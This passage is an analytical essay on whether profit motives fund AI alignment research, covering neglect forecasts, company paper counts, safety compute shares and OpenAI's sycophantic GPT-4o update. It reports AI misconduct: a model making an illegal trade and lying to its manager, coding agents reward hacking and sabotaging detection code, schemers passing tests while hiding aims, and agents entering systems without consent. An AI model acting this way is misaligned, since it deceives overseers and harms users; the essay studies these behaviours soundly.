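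Regulators can require a minimum level of safety regardless of who pays for it. In Tsoy's model, such standards raise spending on safety, though strict ones may slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. For catastrophic risk, it is hard to choose what to regulate. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the audits could lower risk by improving safety work, but that the race would continue at the same pace because each lab would still gain as much from hurrying. In Gan's model, one lab slowing down also has little effect, because its rivals only partly match the slowdown.

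## Which alignment problems have a commercial payoff and which do not?

A model that follows instructions better can win customers within weeks, while a theorem about rational agents may never win any. To forecast which kinds of research would thrive without help, Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten areas out of ten for neglect in 2015, in 2020 and, as a prediction, in 2030. The higher the score, the more neglected the area. He called the scores entirely subjective. Seven of the ten areas bear on alignment and its neighbours:

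| Research area | What researchers try to do | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Work out from people's choices what a system should do | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several systems that interact | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Robustness | Keep a system reliable when conditions differ from its training | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability | Make a system's reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 6 | 2 |
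| Side-effect minimisation | Stop a system doing damage on the way to its goal | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Make people and firms answerable for what their systems do | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | Define agency and rational choice mathematically | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Critch scored interpretability and accountability relative to the amount of work he thought they deserved, not by headcount, so a growing field can still score high.

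### Why some scores fall and others don't

Neglect of preference learning drops to zero because companies can't do without it. Advertisers have always needed to predict what people want, and anyone selling an AI system needs to do the same. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Critch said that getting one system to do what one customer wants would not be neglected, "because it's so profitable". He said academics had neglected the subject only while AI wasn't worth much money.

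Robustness also has a commercial payoff. A self-driving car trained on dry roads has to cope with rain, or at least notice the rain and pull over, before anyone will buy it. Critch couldn't imagine Uber, Google or Amazon releasing products without checking for robustness.

Critch predicts the largest fall in neglect for interpretability, six points in fifteen years. In 2020 he saw no company beating its rivals through better tools for looking inside its models, and no advertisements for "transparency engineers". He expected both to change within about a decade, once engineers' poor understanding of their own systems began to delay new products.

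Neglect of accountability research falls more slowly. A drug company that wants to work with dangerous viruses must show that it can handle them, follow protocols and accept outside audits. In 2020 a technology company could build a dangerous system in private under almost no rules. Critch thought public distrust of such secrecy was growing, but there was very little technical work on accountability to build on.

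Side-effect minimisation remains neglected because courts find it easier to punish a harm with one responsible party than a harm that several parties cause together. Companies will therefore learn to avoid harms they alone would be responsible for and do too little to prevent shared ones.

He gave no commercial reason to expect improvement in agent foundations. He estimated that about half of the world's progress in the field came from one small non-profit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he saw little growth in universities.

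### How the forecasts look now

The forecast year is still four years off, but some of the predictions have been partly tested. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest groups were human feedback, interpretability and robustness, the areas where Critch had predicted that neglect would nearly vanish.

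Interpretability may have arrived there by a different route than he described. Anthropic wrote most of the companies' interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suspected that its values and history explained this better than any general commercial motive. If so, a change of leadership at Anthropic alone could raise the score again.

Critch's forecast for agent foundations now looks too hopeful. He had credited MIRI with half the field, but by 2024 MIRI had moved away from the subject because it had grown pessimistic about getting significant results in time. His forecast for accountability looks roughly right. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose AI systems, but the White House accord has no penalties.

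A low neglect score is also weak evidence that anyone has solved the problem. Preference learning was well funded by 2025, but the coding agents Gleave described were still hacking their rewards.

### What the critics disputed

Most of the researchers who commented on Critch's post argued about how much each area helps to prevent extinction, not about the neglect scores. Critch gave preference learning and robustness only 1 out of 10 on that measure because he thought progress in them mainly lets companies release powerful systems sooner.

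Paul Christiano objected that this assumes a fixed bar for release. If a company releases a system once its reliability reaches 95 out of 100, a better robustness method lets it release earlier, but the public gets a reliability of 95 either way. If the company instead trades qualities off, releasing once reliability and speed add up to 150, the same method may lead it to release a slower, more reliable system. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real release decisions that he could treat it as the only factor. Neither offered data. If Critch is right, much of what companies spend on robustness helps them release sooner but makes the public hardly any safer.

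Christiano also defended the direct case for alignment work, arguing that if developers can control what their systems are trying to do, fewer highly competent systems will do things nobody wants. Vanessa Kosoy thought priorities depended partly on whether alignment with a single user would be solved in time anyway, and she was less convinced than Critch that researchers should look beyond single-user alignment.

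A commenter called Nisan raised the objection most relevant to profit, doubting that companies would do enough even on single-user alignment. A product can pass the company's internal review and provoke no immediate lawsuits, yet be far from aligned enough to avoid a catastrophe. I think this is the best criticism of the scores, because a neglect score of 0 would hide that gap.

Commenting on regulation, Rohin Shah pointed out that preference learning and robustness could turn a vague legal demand, such as a ban on chatbots posing as human, into something a developer can train for and check. Daniel Filan warned that many demands for accountability are unjust, since established firms often capture their regulators and use the rules against newcomers.

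### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Counting papers misses research that companies keep to themselves, so Delaney and colleagues also considered what a company would gain from each type of work. Research can improve a company's reputation, which attracts customers and recruits and limits the damage from a public failure. Some research is necessary to comply with regulation, and some makes the product more useful. The researchers left out the values of founders and staff, partly because it is unclear how those values affect the choice of research.

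| Approach | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback | Fewer offensive answers | Fewer prohibited outputs | Large and quick |
| Interpretability | Weak with customers, good for hiring | Helps to meet rules on explaining decisions, but may invite them | Indirect, possibly large |
| Robustness | Fewer public embarrassments | Strict proof likely for cars, surgery and weapons | Opens up high-stakes uses |
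| Safety evaluations | Supports a claim to be safe, unless the system fails | Governments increasingly require them | Some lessons for building stronger systems |
| Curbing power-seeking | Small while the danger lies in the future | Hard to write rules, though liability may help | May make agents less capable |
| Honesty | Builds trust | Strict rules unlikely soon | Large |
| Safety by design | Little public attention | Hard to mandate | None soon |
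| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | Fewer leaks of personal data | Helps with privacy law | Little |
| Model organisms | May alarm the public | May bring new rules and liability | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | Weak, since blame is unclear | Hard to write rules | Grows as agents spread |
| Control of untrusted models | Mostly among experts | No relevant rules | Allows wider deployment |

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep underfunding three of these. One was model organisms of misalignment, models that researchers deliberately build to show a dangerous trait so that they can study it. In one experiment, models trained to be deceptive generally remained deceptive after safety training. Such results help anyone deciding how far to trust safety training, but they do little for the company that produces them. Engineers learn little about improving the product from a small, deliberately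 flawed model, and newspapers may report that the company is building deceptive AI. The experiment can even increase the company's legal exposure, because a court is more likely to find negligence if the company knew its product might be unsafe. Anthropic's researchers pioneered the method anyway, so one firm may keep funding it against its own incentives.

They were also doubtful about multi-agent safety, the study of risks that arise when AI systems interact. In the 2010 flash crash, trading algorithms helped briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market, though none of their owners intended it. Such events are hard to write rules against because nobody is clearly to blame. Companies may also need to test their systems together, which could raise antitrust concerns and make them reveal trade secrets. There was still some interest. DeepMind had built tests of cooperation among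 agents, and senior people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind sat on the board of a foundation that supports such work.

Safety by design means building AI in ways that give strong reasons to expect it to be safe, such as a mathematical proof that the risk stays below some level. This might require moving away from deep learning, the method behind nearly all current systems, and the first provably safe systems may be simpler and less capable than their competitors. A company that expects deep learning to keep improving has little reason to fund a slower alternative. The British government has put £59 million into the proof-based approach.

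They expected companies to do more work on honesty and control if early results were promising. These are all judgements about incentives made in 2024, and their readings of particular motives could be wrong.

### Four tests for a commercial payoff

Critch and Delaney and colleagues give many separate reasons, but the same few facts about a problem keep deciding the answer.

1. Does the failure appear in today's products? If it lies in the future, customers can't complain about it.
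2. Does the buyer notice it? An offensive answer is obvious, and a hidden aim is not.
3. Can a victim trace the harm to one firm? If not, the firm risks neither its reputation nor a lawsuit.
4. Does the fix cost performance? If it does, the company pays an alignment tax on every sale.

In the earlier decision rule, the first two tests affect the product gain $G$, the third affects the company's loss $L$, and a yes to the fourth reduces $G$. The payoff is best when the first three answers are yes and the last is no. The answers below are judgements, and those in the middle rows are the most open to dispute.

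| Problem | In today's products? | Buyer notices? | Traceable to one firm? | Fix costs performance? | Commercial payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Yes | At once | Yes | Usually improves it | Strong |
| Reward hacking in coding | Yes | Often, when the code fails | Yes | Little | Strong for hacks that people catch |
| Resistance to manipulated inputs | Yes | After an attack | Usually | Some, through extra caution | Strong where the customer is the victim |
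| Scalable oversight | Yes, and growing | Seldom | Only if the error comes out | Extra checking costs money | Mixed |
| Scheming | Signs of it, mostly in tests | Not if the model is good at it | Yes, if anyone detects it | Unknown | Strong for removing signs, weak for a cure |
| Very rare catastrophic failures | Not at full scale | No | Perhaps, but the firm can't cover the damage | Testing causes delay | Weak |
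| Readable model reasoning | Yes | Sometimes | Hardly ever | Possibly a lot, later | Positive now, fragile |
| Failures among many agents | Beginning to | The damage, but not its cause | No | Some, through slower agents | Weak between firms |
| Agent foundations | No | No | No harm to trace | No product to slow | Close to none |

Instruction following clearly has a commercial payoff, and agent foundations clearly does not. But the fact that no company will fund a research area doesn't by itself mean that somebody else should. Critch rated agent foundations 3 out of 10 for helpfulness, partly because a better theory of how people decide could also help advertisers manipulate them.

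### Cheating on code and tricked agents

Suppose a coding agent cheats on 50 of every 1,000 tasks, and customers catch 40 of the cheats. The company uses the complaints to train the agent. The agent may learn to stop cheating, or it may learn to avoid only the kinds of cheating that customers catch. Complaints fall to zero and the sales figures look the same in both cases, but in the second, customers still get ten bad programs in every thousand.

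The company can still find out which has happened by writing extra tests that the agent never sees and running the finished programs against them. It has a reason to pay for this, because a customer could discover one of the ten next year and trace it back. So profit gives companies a reason to address some failures beyond the visible ones, as long as somebody can check the work cheaply.

Companies have an even stronger commercial reason to protect their systems against manipulated inputs, because attackers keep exposing the failures. If an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction and sends a customer's files to a stranger, the customer soon learns about the theft. Delaney and colleagues note that robustness can reduce peak performance by making a system more cautious, but they think customers in high-stakes settings will often accept this. The commercial incentive is weaker when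 the customer is the one manipulating the system. Someone who tricks a model into explaining how to make a weapon gets what he wanted, and the victims are other people. The company's motive to prevent this then has to come from concern for its reputation or from the law.

### Work that buyers cannot check

Scalable oversight is a set of methods for judging AI work that people cannot easily check unaided. Companies already have a reason to pay for one version, in which a model grades another model's answers against written principles, because it replaces some of the expensive human raters. Other versions are further from use. In debate, two copies of a model argue for and against an answer and a person picks the winner. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person works with many copies of a trusted model, researchers train a stronger model to imitate the team, and the process repeats.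 Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer techniques that are nearly ready because they bring returns sooner.

The market rewards better oversight when customers eventually discover the mistakes. A law firm that can't spot an error in a long contract may discover it three years later in court, and will then want a better system. If an AI company asks a model to plan the safety training of its successor, a subtle flaw in the plan may not be discovered until the successor is in use. Customers of today's model will never see the flaw, so the company needs a reason other than their demand to care about it.

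### Why buyers may settle for hidden scheming

Businesses that buy agents don't want them to scheme. Delaney and colleagues describe a simulation in which researchers told GPT-4 to trade shares profitably and legally, and then gave it an inside tip. GPT-4 made the illegal trade, reasoned that it should not admit this, and invented an innocent explanation for its manager.

But training might stop a model's visible deception either by giving it aims it has no reason to hide or by teaching it to hide its real aims better. Penalising every lie a tester catches encourages both, since a model can avoid the penalty by being honest or by lying where nobody looks. Hidden tests worked for the coding agent because it couldn't detect them, but a competent schemer behaves well whenever it suspects a test, so more tests may produce more good behaviour without revealing its aims.

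Delaney and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars produced fewer emissions in official tests than on the road. Buyers wanted cleaner cars and regulators checked emissions, but the test results satisfied both until the cheating came out. Volkswagen knew about the cheating, whereas a company with a scheming model would be deceived too.

Suppose, for illustration, that a real cure for scheming costs $50 million, while training away the signs that buyers and testers can detect costs $5 million. Either one reassures customers and brings in $100 million. A company interested only in money picks the cheaper one unless the cure is worth another $45 million to it. If the company has $1 trillion to lose, the cure is worth that much once it cuts the probability of ruin by 0.0045 percentage points more than the cosmetic fix does. A board that took scheming seriously would easily accept that.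 But it would still need evidence that the expensive treatment was the real cure, and the model would pass the same tests after either treatment.

A company that has solved scheming can't charge more for it, because its rivals can make the same claim and customers can't tell the difference. Better interpretability could change this. If a buyer's own experts could look inside a model and find a hidden aim, a company could charge more for an honest model. This is a reason to think interpretability is one of the more promising areas where commercial and safety interests overlap, though the tools would have to work on models that are trying to conceal something.

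Methods for controlling untrusted models, which aim to prevent harm even if a model is misaligned, have a more immediate payoff. In one scheme, a weaker model that the company trusts reads code written by a stronger one and flags possible backdoors (secret ways into a program) for people to review. The company can then sell the stronger model without first proving that it is honest, and customers can see the checks in operation. But the checks don't change the stronger model's aims, so safety depends on the weaker model continuing to catch the stronger one's attempts to do harm.

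### What readable reasoning costs

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of bad intent. At present this written reasoning is also commercially useful, because engineers use it to find out why a model went wrong and customers can check whether the answer follows from the steps. Delaney and colleagues list it among the ways to make AI more honest, but warn that it may not match the process that produced the answer.

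The payoff could reverse if a model could reason more cheaply in a form people can't read, such as a private shorthand or strings of internal numbers. Suppose an answer costs 1 cent to compute, and the reasoning behind it costs 9 cents in readable text or 3 cents in a private shorthand. Each question then costs 10 cents with readable reasoning instead of 4. On a billion questions a year, the company spends an extra $60 million. By Jan Leike's measure, that is an alignment tax of 150%, far above the 10% that already worried him. These prices are invented, but any large saving would put the same pressure on a company whose rivals had switched to unreadable reasoning.

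Readable reasoning also has a less obvious drawback. When it contains something alarming, the quickest fix is to train the model not to write such things. That makes the product look better, but it may teach the model to leave out its real reasons. A company that wants the reasoning to stay informative has to forgo this fix and accept ugly passages that a customer or journalist might see. Customers who read only the final answers lose nothing from the fix and would probably prefer it. Sycophancy raises a similar problem, because users can like it.

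### Failures too rare to notice

Critch calculates that if AI systems perform an operation a million times, each operation must be safe with a probability of about 99.99994% for people to be just 55% sure that none of them leads to disaster.

Customers can't supply that standard. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in 100 million tasks. A customer who gives it 100,000 tasks a year would wait an average of 1,000 years to see a failure, so they have no reason to pay for a safer system. But 10,000 such customers would see an average of ten disasters a year between them. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100 million, the company would need about 300 million realistic trials without a failure. A rival that skips the trials can release earlier, with a product that looks just as good to customers.

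Companies pay for some tests of dangerous abilities because governments ask for them and a good result helps the company's reputation. Delaney and colleagues worry that these incentives also give companies a reason to design tests that are easy to pass. Hiring outside testers only partly helps, since testers who want more work have a reason to be lenient, as some financial auditors have been.

### Failures that belong to nobody

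Critch forecast that multi-agent reinforcement learning would not be neglected at all by 2030, yet he thought failures among many systems were the most likely to kill everyone. These views are compatible because companies have every reason to make their own agents cooperate. A firm with 1,000 warehouse robots loses money when they block one another, so it will pay to prevent that. Critch worried that this work would mostly help companies run large fleets of machines that might themselves endanger people.

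Nobody has the same commercial reason to make one firm's agents safe around another's. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch compared the result to an American medical bill. A patient sees a doctor and later learns that the insurer never authorised the visit. The insurer, receptionist, billing specialist and doctor could each have prevented this, and none of them wanted it, but preventing it was nobody's specific job. Critch expects the worst AI failures to look like this. Such a failure can happen without any one system being misaligned, since every agent may be doing what its owner asked.

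Christiano was less worried. He argued that if each system faithfully represents its user, the systems can take part in markets and democracies much as people do, and firms and governments can use aligned systems too. Critch answered that making everybody's agents more powerful and more obedient doesn't make society safer, and could speed up a destructive outcome. He wanted systems whose behaviour outsiders could also inspect and accept as fair. A customer gains very little from having such an agent himself, because most of the benefit goes to the people his agent deals with.

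## What alignment research do AI companies actually fund?

Companies publish research more readily than budgets, so most of what outsiders know about their priorities comes from counting papers. Delaney and colleagues counted papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on technical work that makes an AI system less likely to cause a large accident or to help somebody misuse it. They included a paper if Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI had put it on its website, or if its first author worked at one of the three. They found 80, assigned each to the one category that fitted it best, and used their incentive analysis to forecast which categories would grow.

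| Area | Papers | Share | Forecast for company effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback | 31 | 39% | Stays high |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | Stays high |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Stays high |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Stays high |
| Curbing power-seeking | 3 | 4% | Rises if systems start seeking power |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Rises if results are promising |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Stays low |
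| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Rises somewhat |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1% | Stays low |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Stays low |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | 0% | Rises if outsiders show that it works |

The four largest areas account for 69 of the 80 papers, and a company can expect to gain from all four. The areas with the fewest papers mostly deal with dangers that no customer has encountered yet. This is roughly what you would expect if companies chose topics for profit.

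The largest category, better human feedback, includes both tuning that improves next month's chatbot and research with less obvious commercial value, on how people could supervise systems that know more than they do. In one OpenAI experiment, a much weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman system, which no customer was asking for in 2023. Delaney and colleagues didn't divide the 31 papers between the two kinds of work, so the 39% is an upper limit on the share of papers about profitable tuning.

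### What the count leaves out

Published papers leave out research that companies keep to themselves. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons for this secrecy. A company has reason to keep a method from competitors if it makes a system both safer and more capable. A paper on resisting attacks may help attackers, so they suspect that companies do more robustness work than the ten papers suggest. Sometimes nobody wants to write the paper. The first reason matters most here because it applies to profitable work. If companies hide their most profitable alignment research, their research as a whole is more focused on products than their published papers are.

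The search rules also affected the result. To find papers that weren't on company websites, Delaney and colleagues searched a public archive for titles containing certain words. Multi-agent safety scores zero partly because DeepMind's tests of how AI agents cooperate are called Melting Pot, which contains none of those words. The researchers also left out work by Google Brain, Google's other large AI laboratory, from before it merged with DeepMind in April 2023.

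These rules matter most for interpretability. Anthropic wrote 12 of the 19 papers in that category by the main tally, or 12 of 17 according to a sentence elsewhere in the same analysis. OpenAI and Google DeepMind together published at most seven in two and a half years. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the count missed about half of his company's output. He listed three missing papers, two more that would qualify under a looser definition, and two blog posts that he thought were as good as the short research updates Anthropic got credit for. Those updates counted because Anthropic's website calls them papers. Oscar Delaney replied that the missing papers hadn't matched the search, and that adding them by hand for one company would be unfair to the others.

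Including all seven of Conmy's items would lower Anthropic's share of the category from 63% to 46%, which is still large for one of three companies. Anthropic's history could explain much of the interest in interpretability even then, but the other two companies would look less indifferent to it.

Papers also differ in how much work they take. One may take a single researcher two weeks and another may take twenty people a year. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, a post named after the think tank that published the count, called the method crude because it ignores how good the papers are and misses useful work that never becomes a paper. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the paper that introduced control, commented that counting papers wasn't going to be a good strategy at all. He is probably right about quality, but the narrower question here is where companies put their attention, and differences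 in length or quality can't easily explain a gap of 31 papers to one.

### Company papers and university papers

Comparing companies with universities helps to separate what companies neglect from what everybody neglects. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They used an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. When a paper had authors at several institutions, they credited each institution with a fraction of it.

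Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies' generative AI papers were also far more influential, averaging 78 citations to the universities' 22. In safety research, the companies' most cited work was on aligning and testing models, mostly before release. Universities did most of the work on bias.

The two counts agree on this broad pattern, but they are not independent, because Strauss and colleagues took some of their Anthropic and OpenAI papers from Delaney and colleagues' list. Strauss and colleagues' data also include OpenAI's short announcement of InstructGPT but not the InstructGPT paper. They estimate that the paper had 13,000 citations, so company alignment work has had more influence than their totals show.

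They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They found about 67 company papers, or 4% of the companies' output, and 217 university papers, or 6% of the universities' output. The companies had 9 papers on medicine and 8 on misinformation, while the universities had 53 on each. The search found no papers from either group on addiction to chatbots or on people forming relationships with them, although families had already sued the chatbot company Character.ai over alleged harm to teenagers.

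The companies nearly matched the universities on only one topic, accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors. The companies published 24 papers on it and the universities 28, although the universities published more than twice as many papers overall. The argument from profit would predict this, because a customer notices an invented fact and complains, while the victim of a phishing email written by a chatbot is usually someone other than the customer.

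These gaps are in research on ordinary harms. Bad medical advice or large amounts of fake news can do serious damage without an AI system pursuing aims of its own, and a company could fill every one of these gaps without making a takeover by a misaligned system any less likely. Only one search category, which contained six company papers, comes close to covering misalignment, because its keywords included reward hacking and sycophancy as well as persuasion. A keyword search will also miss a paper on cheating that never uses the phrase "reward hacking".

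Strauss and colleagues worry that companies focus on speculative risks and neglect people whom AI is hurting now. Most people who fear catastrophic misalignment have the opposite worry. Strauss and colleagues blame this neglect partly on commercial pressure, since a company that studies the harm its product does may create evidence for a lawsuit. They also blame a belief, common among the field's founders, that the gravest danger lies in what a future model might do by itself.

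If they are right about the belief, that is mildly good news for anyone counting on companies to work on catastrophic misalignment, because something besides sales is steering the research. But their evidence is weak. They treat alignment papers as a product of concern about existential risk, while the tuning of InstructGPT shows that the same papers can come from a wish to sell a better model, so counting papers doesn't reveal the motive. A better test would be whether companies also do research that has little to offer customers.

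### Did the neglected areas stay neglected?

Model organisms should have been a good test. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to go on neglecting them, with a possible exception for Anthropic.

Company work on them seems to have grown instead. In March 2025 Anthropic described an experiment in which its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed. Like most customers, it could only talk to the model and could not see its internal workings or training data.

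In June 2025 OpenAI's researchers published a study similar to Anthropic's. They trained models to give bad advice on a narrow subject and found that the models became malicious on unrelated ones. They traced the change to patterns inside the model that resembled a bad character. In November Anthropic went further by using its own commercial training set-up. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat. It also began trying to sabotage code meant to detect cheating, though it hadn't been trained to do so.

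Nobody has repeated the company count with the same rules, so there is no new percentage to compare with the 2024 figure of 1%. Fuller lists of research exist, but they cover the whole field, including universities and charities. In the year to November 2025, researchers published at least 17 pieces on why training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it misbehave widely, and at least 22 on controlling models that might be misaligned. The earlier count included no control papers from companies. These totals fit the forecast that control research would grow once outsiders had shown that it was promising, but they don't show how much of the growth came from companies.

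The forecast for safety by design has held up better. In the same year, researchers produced only about five pieces of work on AI with mathematical guarantees, the approach the British government funds, compared with about 44 on a single interpretability method, which breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. They also produced at least 24 pieces on multi-agent safety, split between theory and tools. Much of that work presumably came from outside the companies, so it is weak evidence either way.

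So the incentive analysis was wrong about at least one of its three clearest predictions. One possible explanation is that the values of founders and staff, which the analysis left out, do matter. All three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale AI risk, and researchers who joined for that reason may choose such topics when their managers let them.

Another explanation is that the incentives changed. In 2024 it was fair to say that engineers would learn little about their product from a small flawed model. By late 2025 coding agents were cheating in front of paying customers, and a model that cheats on purpose had become useful to study. The November experiment also produced a fix that a company training coding agents would pay for. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was allowed in this case, it still cheated but mostly didn't go on to sabotage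 anything, apparently because it no longer learned to think of itself as a wrongdoer.

A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post raised a third possibility, that a company might run these experiments hoping they fail. If researchers try hard to build a deceptive model and can't, that suggests alignment is easier than people feared and gives governments a reason to regulate less. This is logically sound, but it doesn't explain why companies kept publishing after the experiments had succeeded.

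The second explanation means the incentive account predicts little about how much companies publish. If a company publishes nothing on a topic, bad publicity can explain it, and if it publishes a lot, a benefit to the product can. The account makes a sharper prediction about which model organisms companies will build. Profit is enough to explain work on dangerous traits that already annoy customers, such as cheating. It explains very little of the work on models that behave perfectly until some distant trigger, so continued work on those would be better evidence that staff and founders are acting on their own concerns. Anthropic's researchers built models of that kind in 2024, before there was much commercial reason to.

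### How much computing goes to safety?

Papers show which topics companies study, but not how much they spend on them. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of the computing it devoted to AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI systems used about 12%, and the two categories may overlap.

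Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing allows a rough estimate of that in dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion, and an estimated $5.93 billion or more went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. If safety took 6% of that $5.93 billion, it received about $356 million in six months, or 4% of the whole bill.

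That estimate could be too high or too low. It applies one week in July to the six months before it, and it counts the company's everyday use of Claude as research. If Anthropic's definition of safety includes the tuning that makes Claude pleasant to use, the amount aimed at catastrophic misalignment is smaller, perhaps much smaller.

R&D World puts Anthropic's total research and development spending for the half-year at $9.74 billion, which leaves about $3.8 billion for salaries and other non-computing costs. If safety took 20% of that remainder, because the work needs many people and fewer chips, its share of the total would be about 11%. If it took only 3%, its share would be just under 5%. The 20% and 3% are invented, but they show that safety's share of staff matters more than its share of computing, and that Anthropic's 6% figure for computing isn't enough to determine safety's share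 of the total. The InstructGPT project gives some reason to expect the higher figure, since by Leike's guess its tuning took a larger share of the cost than of the computing.

Staff numbers are even harder to pin down. A rough outside estimate from 2025 put more than 500 people across the industry on "iterative alignment", which means repeatedly adjusting a model based on its outputs. Most of that work is profitable tuning, and the compilers warned that the number held only "in some sense". The estimate has no matching figure for work on hidden aims or on supervising stronger systems, so it can't show how staff are divided between these kinds of research.

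The companies leave much else undisclosed. Anthropic doesn't reveal how it decides the split of its computing between training, research and customers, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI filed its listing documents confidentially, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it will not go public in 2026, so investors cannot yet read its accounts. OpenAI earlier pledged a fifth of its computing to alignment, but that pledge is not a record of what it spent.

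Anthropic can plainly afford to spend more on safety. Mowshowitz estimates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Doubling the computing for safety over six months would take less than 0.3% of that cash. Chips are scarcer, because the company has more customer demand than it can meet. In the first half of 2026, it took in roughly $6.80 of revenue for each dollar of computing it used to serve paying customers. At that rate, the chips behind $356 million of safety work would have brought in about $2.4 billion in revenue. The extra customers might bring in less than the average one, but the figure gives some idea of what a manager gives up by assigning chips to safety, and why computing for safety can be limited even when the company has plenty of cash.

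A company can also talk about misalignment without spending anything on it. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), the first of the 88 risks that Anthropic lists for investors is that its models have behaved in unintended or misaligned ways and may do so again. Mowshowitz read the same prospectus and thought it treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Listing a risk protects a company from shareholder complaints, so it is poor evidence of how hard the company is working to remove that risk.

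### Two forecasts of the share

In December 2022, Paul Christiano and Gabriel Alfour, who disagreed about how AI development would go, each estimated how much companies would invest in alignment. Christiano, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, expected 5% to 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Alfour, of Conjecture, a company set up to work on alignment, expected 1% to 5%.

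Anthropic's figure is close to the boundary between Christiano's and Alfour's forecasts. Its 6% of research computing would put Christiano narrowly ahead, but the same work is about 4% of all its computing, which is in Alfour's range. Anthropic markets itself on safety, so if its share is typical of the industry or above it, Alfour's forecast looks better for the industry as a whole. This is an inference, since no other company's figure is available to compare.

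Christiano and Alfour disagreed partly about what to count. Christiano predicted that Alfour would look at company spending and say it wasn't real alignment work. For example, Christiano thought using AI assistants to help people supervise AI more carefully was plausibly useful, but he expected Alfour to dismiss it. Alfour said it was hard to tell spending on alignment from spending on public relations in case of a small accident. If alignment includes everything done to make a model follow instructions, the industry may already be well inside Christiano's range. If only work aimed at catastrophic misalignment counts, even Anthropic's 6% is an upper bound.

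Alfour worried more about the quality of alignment research than about its share of resources. Christiano granted that a company could put 30% of its resources into alignment and achieve little, and Alfour thought this was the likely outcome because funders find it very hard to tell good alignment research from bad. Christiano thought researchers could get useful feedback by studying reward hacking in the laboratory before it became dangerous. The model organism experiments of 2025 are a fair start on that work and support his narrower point about feedback. They also used very little computing compared with a training run, which is a reason not to infer too much from a low share of computing.

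Christiano expected the share to rise as the danger became more visible, so a low figure in a year with little visible danger wouldn't refute his forecast. It is hard to describe July 2026 that way, because Anthropic soon told investors that its models had taken harmful actions nobody had asked for. If Anthropic's share is still about 6% after another year of such incidents, it will be hard to defend the forecast by saying that the danger wasn't visible enough.

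## What has happened commercially when AI systems misbehaved?

The argument that profit will pay for alignment depends on misbehaviour costing companies money, and by the end of 2026 there were enough cases to check whether it does. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its chatbot that flattered its users. In 2026 agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic got into the computer systems of organisations that had never agreed to take part in a test. Both failures cost the companies something, but very little of that cost came from customers.

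### How customer approval trained a flatterer

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act impulsively, as OpenAI admitted a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

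The problem came from training. OpenAI still tuned its models by reinforcement learning, as it had with InstructGPT, but now combined several reward signals, which scored answers for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

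A small change in how training signals are weighted can be enough to push a model towards flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user approval carries 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. If it carries 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. These scores are made up, and OpenAI did not publish its real weights.

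OpenAI had a chance to stop the launch, because some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. The company launched the model based on the users' approval, and later said this was the wrong decision.

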